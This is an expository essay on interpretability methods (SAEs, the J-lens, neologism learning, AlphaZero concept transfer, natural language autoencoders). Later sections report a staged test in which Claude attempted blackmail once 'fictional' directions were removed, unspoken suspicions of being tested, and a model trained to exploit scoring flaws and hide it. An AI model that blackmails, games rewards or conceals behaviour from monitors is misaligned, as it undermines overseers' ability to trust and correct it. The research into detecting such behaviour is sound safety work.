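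This label expresses a human concept by Freiesleben's standard, because mathematicians use it and understand one another when they do. It would fail a stricter test that required most people to understand it. It also doesn't resemble the usual examples of features, such as "animal" or "has four legs". The short versions of the naming definition don't specify whether the vocabulary includes formulas.

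A formula can predict a unit's activation on numbers the labeler never saw and help explain what the network does with them, as a good label should. This is a reason to include formulas in the vocabulary. However, the network's weights also define a formula for every unit, so a vocabulary that includes formulas of any length gives every unit a name. The same problem arises when a label may join any number of words with "or".

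A length limit would allow the frequency label and rule out a printout of the weights. But the frequency label is short only because mathematicians have a symbol for the cosine. Defining the cosine using only addition and multiplication would require an infinite sum.

People can also give a whole method an informal name. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task sometimes average the two points on the circle instead of rotating one by the other. They called rotation the Clock algorithm and averaging the Pizza algorithm. The names are easy to remember, but knowing them isn't enough to predict an activation.

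### Numbers in full language models

The network that added modulo 113 did nothing else, so it might have been a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar method in three general language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They could approximate a model's representation of a number from 0 to 99 with its size and its position on four circles:

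$$h(x)\approx C\,\big[x,\ \cos(2\pi x/T),\ \sin(2\pi x/T)\big]_{T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

Here $C$ is a matrix that places these quantities in the model's activations. Together they trace a helix, a curve like a coiled spring.

Some of the circles have everyday names. For $T=2$, the cosine is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a labeler could write "even". The circle for $T=10$ gives the last digit. The circle for $T=100$ has no such name, although the model uses the same kind of mathematics for all four. A list that included "even" but left out the others would split a single method according to which parts people have words for.

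Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) found another curved representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When lines of text have a fixed width, the model has to start a new line if the next word won't fit. It represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position along a curve that winds through several dimensions. Some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, compare this curve with a similar one for the line width by rotating one relative to the other, which shows how much room is left.

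SAE latents divide the curve into overlapping stretches, each active over a range of counts. A labeler could accurately call one "about 40 characters into the line". But a list of such labels omits the shape of the curve and the rotation, which make the comparison possible. The number of latents depends partly on the SAE, because a larger one can divide the same curve more finely.

Asking the model how it works may not help. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues note that when researchers asked a language model to add, its account of its method had little to do with how it reached the result.

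### Image patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that people don't notice. They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, with no mention of people. Suppose an image $x$ has a label $y$ of either 1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after someone makes the most harmful small change $\delta$ to the image:

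$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

Researchers tested whether features that are useful but not robust carry real information. They took photographs from a standard set with ten categories and altered each one very slightly. People still saw a dog, for example, but an existing classifier now classified it as "cat". The researchers labeled the altered picture "cat", trained a new classifier only on pictures altered and relabeled this way, and tested it on ordinary photographs.

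Nearly all the training labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier labeled 63 percent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Another version gave each category the label of the next one on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". Accuracy fell to 44 percent, but this result is stronger evidence that the classifier used something other than visible shapes. A classifier that relied on those shapes would have learned to call dogs frogs, and would have mislabeled every ordinary dog.

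The experiment shows that a network can use real regularities that people don't see, but those regularities may still have short descriptions. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they have a name for it and can measure it. Someone might briefly describe one of these image patterns by the frequencies and directions it contains.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also raised doubts about how general the patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, they found that the patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images.

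### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Another place to look for computation without a short description is an SAE's error, the part of an activation that it fails to reproduce. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of this error from the original activation. The rest seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features of the usual kind, and larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. This part of the error also accounted for its share of the drop in the model's performance when the researchers replaced activations with the SAE's copies, so it wasn't just harmless noise.

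The SAE's error may come from features nobody has words for, but it could have other causes. The SAE may lack latents for rare concepts that already have names. It may also reproduce a curved representation badly because it builds everything from straight directions, in which case a short formula might describe what is missing.

A counting argument gives a more general reason to expect that networks compute things with no short description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $2^{156}$, possible ten-word labels. If a unit either fires or stays inactive on each of 1,000 passages, there are $2^{1000}$ possible firing patterns, so almost all of them have no perfect ten-word label. But training favors patterns that help predict text, and those may be much easier to describe than random ones.

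Proving that a unit has no short description is much harder than failing to find one. An investigator who tries a thousand labels without success has ruled out only those labels. Computer scientists have also proved that no program can find the shortest description of every pattern.

### Has anyone found a concept that people cannot learn?

No one has confirmed a case of a network using a concept that people cannot learn. AlphaFold's unknown structure is hypothetical, and grandmasters learned some of the unfamiliar chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero. People cannot see the image patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but that does not show that people cannot understand them.

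To make a convincing case that a network uses a concept people can't learn, an investigator would have to show that the network uses the concept, that the concept predicts new data, and that capable people still can't learn it after good teaching and plenty of practice. Even then, a better teacher might succeed, so repeated failures would make the claim more likely without proving it.

It is much easier to show that a computation is too large for anyone to keep in mind at once than to show that it uses a concept people can't understand. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. A person might understand any one of them and still be unable to follow them all together. This is a limit on memory, and it could exist even if people could understand every concept involved.

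### The words a model is disposed to say

These examples don't show how much of a language model's ordinary computation nobody has words for. Gurnee and colleagues measured something related in July 2026. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find how much of a model's activation is in a form that the model could put into words.

The method starts with the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to it would affect the final layer's activation at that position and every later one. They then average the results over positions and over 1,000 passages:

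$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

A language model normally multiplies its final activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for each token it could produce next. Applying the same step to $J_\ell h_\ell$ turns an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of tokens:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

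The function norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, softmax doesn't change the order of the tokens, and the rescaling divides all their scores by the same number. A token $w$'s rank therefore depends only on the product $d_\ell(w)\cdot h_\ell$, where $d_\ell(w)$ is a fixed direction for that token.

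In this work, a representation is "verbalizable" if, on average across many contexts, it makes the model more likely to say a certain word now or later, even if the model doesn't say that word in the current text. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6".

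They call the verbalizable part of the activations the J-space. It includes only activations made by adding up a few token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Without a limit on their number, these directions could combine to produce any activation, because the model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions.

### A small share of each concept

To find out how much of a concept is verbalizable, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "Tell me about soccer" and recorded its activation just before the reply. They subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector, a list of numbers specific to soccer. They found the combination of 16 token directions that best matched this vector and treated it as the verbalizable part. Across concepts and layers, it typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

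The verbalizable part, though small, had most of the effect on what the model said. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped one concept for another at every position in the text, using either the verbalizable part or the remainder, scaled to the same size. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials with the verbalizable part and 5 percent with the remainder.

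Two other measurements also gave small shares. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the total variance in the model's activations, after a correction for what random directions would explain. At most about 15 percent of SAE latents lined up with a few token directions, not counting latents that mainly produce the next word.

None of these figures measures the share of computation that people can't name. The label "soccer" accurately describes the whole concept vector for soccer, including the other 93 percent, but it doesn't explain what the separate directions within that 93 percent do.

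### Sayable and nameable are different

A person may be able to name something that the model is not disposed to say, and the reverse can also happen.

| | People can name it | People have no name for it so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model is disposed to say it | "Spider" in the question about legs | Some lens readouts whose top words make no sense to researchers |
| The model is not disposed to say it | The length of a line while the model wraps text | Possibly some of what SAEs fail to reproduce |

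Line length is an especially clear case. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. In one passage, the model broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When they changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties, using the directions for those numbers, the line break did not move.

When researchers asked how many characters the line had, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The same change now made it answer "65". The model could use the count for either task, but used its verbalizable form only to answer the question. People can name the count in both cases.

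Many SAE latents outside the J-space also have clear labels. One responds to the loop variable in code that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Gurnee and colleagues write that such latents "encode no nameable concept", although they print a label for each example. It would be more accurate to say that the model isn't disposed to name them.

*Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes an informal attempt to test this distinction in Llama 3.3 70B. The author split concept vectors for words such as "elephants" and "secrecy" into a verbalizable part and a remainder, then added each separately to the model's activations. When asked whether it noticed an inserted thought, the model named the concept in 80 percent of trials with the verbalizable part and in none with the remainder. A natural language autoencoder, which describes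 activations in words, named the concept every time with either part.

However, the result depends heavily on where the author drew the boundary between the verbalizable part and the remainder. With 200 directions counted as verbalizable, the model named the concept about half the time from the remainder and never from the part those directions captured. After trying other cut-offs, the author chose 2,000. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so 2,000 perpendicular directions would capture about 24 percent of a random vector, and the chosen ones captured only about 30 percent of the concept vectors. The inserted activations were also artificial. Still, the experiment illustrates that a person with another tool may be able to name something the model fails to report.

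### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens also misses some things that the model can output in words, because it has directions only for single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest of the word.

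Gurnee and colleagues partly addressed this with another method, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that the word would naturally complete and averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. Its success rate stayed roughly constant as concepts went from one to four tokens, while the J-lens's success rate fell sharply. But the template lens can only return concepts that someone has put on the list in advance.

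Numbers may be a harder case. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that many models split numbers into separate digits. A model could have one direction for twenty-two without having a token for it.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is consistent with this kind of mismatch. At the same strength, exchanging token directions changed the model's answers about countries in 42 of 48 trials but never changed its answers about relations between numbers. The researchers suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't match their tokens. Representations spread over several circles, like the ones Kantamneni and Tegmark found, would fit the second explanation.

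### What the model can do without its words

Gurnee and colleagues also tested what the model could do when they suppressed its verbalizable representations. They removed the ten most active token directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was likely to say next, so that the removal would not prevent it from giving its answer.

The model still wrote fluently. It did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, finding answers in a passage and recognizing ungrammatical sentences. But its accuracy on questions that required combining two facts fell to nearly zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

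Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. However, in the full results, performance on multiple-choice questions about facts was unaffected, but the model did much worse on trivia questions that required it to produce the answer itself. Recognizing the right answer may therefore need less of the J-space than producing one.

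A model can also use the same knowledge in two ways, one for answering questions about a passage and another for continuing it. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it processed a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

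This test shows that a list of the words in the lens would leave out enough computation to write fluent Spanish. It doesn't isolate the computation that people can't name, because the model kept everything outside the ten directions, including many representations that people can name, such as verb tense and the structure of a citation.

### An inventory that looks complete

Under the strong version of the naming definition, a list of a model's labeled units can be complete even if unlabeled units control much of its behavior. Similarly, a model can have no deception feature and still deceive people. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

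An auditor could instead report how well the model works using only the parts on the list. Let $L$ be the model's usual prediction error, $L_{\text{none}}$ its error when a layer's activations are removed, and $L_{\text{list}}$ its error when only the listed parts of that layer remain. The share of the layer's contribution that the list preserves is

$$R=\frac{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{list}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L}$$

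If the three errors are 2, 10 and 2.4, then $R$ is 95 percent, but even a small increase in error can represent a large loss of ability. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with the copies made by an SAE with 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This test kept all the latents, including any that nobody could label accurately.

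$R$ is an average, so it can also hide a failure on rare behavior. The auditor would therefore need to measure the same share on examples of that behavior.

### Does the named part matter most?

A defender of the naming definition can reply that the parts people can name may be the most important for deliberate reasoning. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, and built a representation of each step without using the J-lens. The verbalizable part typically explained about 10 to 15 percent of this representation's variance, but swapping it for another changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent of trials, and in 6 percent when the researchers prevented the verbalizable part from changing too. In the same commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports replicating the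 paper's core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

The verbalizable part can also affect decisions that matter for safety. In 180 trials of a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive, the model never attempted it. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials.

This is a strong reply for the tasks the researchers studied, but it is partly a matter of definition. They call a task automatic if the model can do it without the J-space, and suggest that this could serve as a working definition. Non-automatic reasoning would then depend on the J-space by definition. Their finding that the J-space matters for answering two-step questions doesn't have this problem, because those questions require an intermediate step whatever the lens shows.

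Words in the lens may also name the results of a computation without describing how the model reached them. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates $(4+17)\times2+7$, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. An investigator can follow the order of the steps from these numbers, but can't tell whether the model got from 4 and 17 to 21 by rotation, from memory or in some other way. The intermediate results would be enough for many audits, but an investigator who wanted to predict when the addition would fail might also need the method.

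The reply is weakest for behavior that training has made routine. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic and bypass the J-space, as line wrapping does, and they don't consider monitoring the J-space sufficient for safety. An auditor who suspects this can swap the relevant words in the lens and see whether the behavior changes. If it doesn't, something other than those words is probably driving it.

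## Can new words or longer descriptions close the gap?

Image classifiers contained high-low frequency detectors before researchers coined a name for them. A defender of the naming definition can make the same point about most examples of nameless computation. If the vocabulary $V$ can grow, a unit that matches no label today may match one coined later. A labeler who is allowed to write a whole paragraph might not need a new word.

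### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Researchers mostly look inside networks for concepts that people already have, so they miss those that only the machine has. A possible example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and may have depended on a pattern that nobody had noticed. People also have new words that machines handle poorly. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word of a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation.

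Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose bridging the gap with neologisms, and they say a good one is neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies to everything, so it conveys very little. They also say people should be able to learn a new word from what they already know, and that it should combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

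A new word can also keep researchers from assuming that a neuron's concept matches a human one. They will tend to assume this if they call the concept "sentiment". Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, reminds them that they still have to check. The familiar label "coffee" was misleading for the latent that fired on "coffin".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but argue that a long description would be too cumbersome to use in place of a word, like having to describe a house whenever one wanted to mention it. This is a good reason to coin words, but it weakens any limit on the length of labels, because a one-word label can stand for a 200-word description that a newcomer still has to learn.

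### Training one word and freezing the rest

Neologism learning adds one new token to a language model and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it:

1. Choose a behavior, such as answering in one sentence. Collect questions, each with an answer that shows the behavior and an ordinary answer that doesn't.
2. Add a request containing the new word to each question, in the form "Give me a ___ answer". The word starts with the embedding of some unrelated word.
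3. Adjust the new embedding until the model prefers the answers that show the behavior.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Replace the word with the model's description in new requests, and measure whether the behavior still appears.

The third step solves

$$\min_{e_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\big]$$

where $e_w$ is the new embedding, $x$ is the question with the request, and $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the answers with and without the behavior. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model finds $y^{+}$ much more probable than $y^{-}$. All other weights stay frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

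Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used the first three steps to teach Google's Gemma two human concepts, one of which was a required answer length. Gemma never complied on the test questions when the prompt asked it to "ensure" that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. When a trained word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length.

The other concept was diversity. The researchers trained a new word on answers that differed from earlier answers to the same question, then had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random finds the right number within $n$ tries with probability $1-(8/9)^n$, or 69 percent after ten tries. Without the new word, Gemma strongly favored 5 and 7, so 100 tries gave it only about a 20 percent chance, close to the 2 in 9 it would have if it guessed only those two numbers. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and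 its chances rose sharply.

They also tried to learn a concept from the model by training a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4. People can use the word to request answers that Gemma rates highly, but they still have to read the answers to work out Gemma's standard.

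### Asking the model for a definition

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added the last two steps. They trained new words for seven behaviors in Gemma 3 4B and tested them on 100 new questions. To get a long description, they asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense the replies into an instruction. They also asked Gemma for synonyms.

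The table shows how far each wording moved Gemma from its ordinary behavior (0 percent) to that of the training answers (100 percent).

| Behavior | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
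| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did almost as well as the words themselves, although Gemma had never trained on descriptions of the behaviors. But the replies Gemini read could show a behavior as well as describe it, so Gemini may have inferred "be brief" from their brevity. A description can also score high without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers scored higher than the word it was supposed to define, but it asked for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, which is only one way to get a question wrong.

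Some of the synonyms would surprise a human reader. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word. The researchers thought this was a failure until they tried adding "Give me a lack answer", which reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. In that respect, "lack" described the trained word better than the phrase the researchers had in mind.

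Other synonyms probably come from the word used to start training. For the new word that made Gemma use "like" more often, Gemma gave the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 percent of the gap. The new word's embedding was initially a copy of the one for "single", so Gemma seems to have listed synonyms for the starting word. Repeating the training from several different starting words would show which synonyms belong to the learned behavior.

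None of these words labels a unit yet, because the researchers defined each one by a behavior they had chosen. To name an SAE latent this way, an investigator could train a word on the contrast between answers that make the latent fire and answers that don't, then ask the model to describe the word. If the best description were something like "lack", it might work for a language model acting as judge but not for people, so the latent would still fail the naming definition.

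In these experiments, Gemma could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the weights a model needs to produce its new word. It uses questions about a trait, as well as requests for it, to improve the model's understanding of the word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out when a model can describe what it has learned.

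### Chess concepts taught without names

People can also learn a network's concept from examples, before anyone has put it into words. AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

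Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it rated lower, recording the network's activations after each move $t$. They then searched for a direction $v$, using as few neurons as possible, that satisfied

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}>v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the chosen continuation and $z_t^{-}$ those along a rejected one. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's plan increases. With the inequality reversed, it represents something the plan avoids. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

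Most of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. The second tested for novelty. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the remainder. Together, the filters left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Passing the second filter shows that a concept is unusual in human play, though people may still have thought of it.

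The four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
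| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. This is encouraging but weak evidence that they learned those particular concepts, because seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have just prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with such experienced players, but they didn't test it with a control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions. They did make that comparison with the AI student, which learned much more from a concept's own examples than from random positions.

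The players never saw a label. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king. This let it sacrifice its queen a few moves later for a long-term advantage. Each part of the plan has a familiar name, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. They deliberately kept their description of another concept rough ("dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board") because they found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. Somebody could call it "concept 7" and explain it by showing the puzzles.

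### A paragraph for every activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) keep the existing vocabulary but use much more of it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as a response to the difficulty of reading the output of earlier tools such as SAEs. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation $h$ from one position in a text and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces $\hat h$, its estimate of the activation. Training aims to reduce the average squared error between the two, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

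$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective doesn't reward readable descriptions. In early experiments, some NLAs produced increasingly garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for straying too far from its earlier style. This makes the descriptions readable but may introduce some of Claude's assumptions about what a language model would be thinking.

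The two models could still have been using a private code within the readable text. To check, Fraser-Taliente's team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight evidence that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. An auditor with a list of labels could also have found a "Russian" latent, but would have had to guess how it related to the user.

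The NLA also revealed suspicions of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not write down. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random positions in each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. But the method can miss such suspicions. On a blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly stated one.

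AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 more successfully with an NLA. Researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in the systems that score a model's answers during training, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. With the NLA, the agents could discover that the model internally represented its behavior as exploiting such flaws, even without access to its training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They had a latent for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the idea that connected the behaviors.

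However, the comparison somewhat favors the NLA. Neither tool was trained on the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, but the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so its weights contained the same knowledge. Some descriptions may have come from that knowledge rather than from the activation the verbalizer was reading.

### When a false sentence gives a good reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared at only one. The rate of false claims changed little as training continued.

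Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective cannot rule out such errors, because it rewards a description that is enough to identify an activation, whether or not it is true. For example, a verbalizer might name a particular Korean king whenever a text is about Korean court history. The reconstructor could learn to convert that name into the right kind of activation, and the pair would score well even on texts that never mention the king.

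Retrieval tests have the same weakness. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method that Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But choosing one item from 1,000 takes only about ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers, and a few words about the topic might supply that. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained directly on the activations also classified them better than the method did.

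A high reconstruction score may not even be far above chance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this by also comparing each reconstruction with activations it was not meant to match:

$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

The floor is the average similarity for those mismatched pairs. If the floor is 0.8, a similarity of 0.9 for the correct pairs becomes a corrected score of 0.5. The corrected score still applies to the whole description, so the paper checks each claim separately.

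Fraser-Taliente's team tried using the reconstructor for that purpose by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims generally damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. False claims also helped the reconstruction more when they were related to the text, as one would expect if a false claim can still be useful for identification.

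More recent evidence shows, however, that the descriptions do contain real information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the language model Qwen3-8B can infer hidden facts about a text, such as an essay writer's native language. The model received either the text itself or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions must have made explicit something that the model could not, or declined to, report from the text alone. But the verbalizer is itself a trained language model and may have made some of the inference, so this result doesn't show how much was already in the activations.

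### Do sentences replace named units?

An auditor who wants a general idea of what a model is doing may not need separate named units. Sentences can express how concepts are related, and they are not limited to a fixed list of latents. Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the description of its activation to one about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

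Sentences are less useful for explaining how a network works. An NLA describes a whole layer's activation at one position, and nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given claim. The NLA also can't show how an earlier unit affects a later one. It is slow too, because describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript, at about 500 tokens per description, would take 5 million tokens of text. An SAE needs only simple arithmetic at each position.

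An NLA may also be able to label directions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. The models were fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed it for most of them. The method worked less well for describing how a direction was constructed. For vectors built like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", the descriptions usually named the result but rarely the subtracted word.

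### How far can the vocabulary stretch?

The AlphaZero study supports the defense that the vocabulary can grow. If world chess champions can learn a concept that nobody has named, the lack of a name today is a poor reason to deny that a unit is a feature. Someone defending the definition can therefore count a concept as nameable if people could learn to use a word for it.

But today's labelers can't apply that test. Someone would have to teach each candidate concept to people and see whether they could use it. At one hour of teaching per latent, testing the roughly 12 million active latents of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would take 6,000 people a full working year, and a failure wouldn't prove that a concept was unlearnable.

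A vocabulary that can grow without limit also brings back the problem of "cat or car". People could learn a new word for "cat face or car front" in a minute, and then the neuron in InceptionV1 would have a perfect one-word label. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's requirements could exclude this word, because most people would have no use for it. But a researcher who studied that neuron every day might well find it useful, so the number of features would depend on what people were working on.

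The defender also has to decide what counts as being able to use a word. In another experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the request contained the word, and 28 percent when it contained examples instead. A person can type this word and get the intended effect with very little understanding of it, because they don't need to be able to tell which of two answers Gemini would assign the higher probability.

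People can understand a word without being able to define it. Most people can't define "game" but easily recognize one, and the grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's moves in new positions without a definition of the concept. An investigator can test for this understanding by giving people the word and some examples, then asking them to sort cases they haven't seen. A person who sorts them correctly understands the word in the sense the naming definition requires, even if they can explain it only by giving another example.
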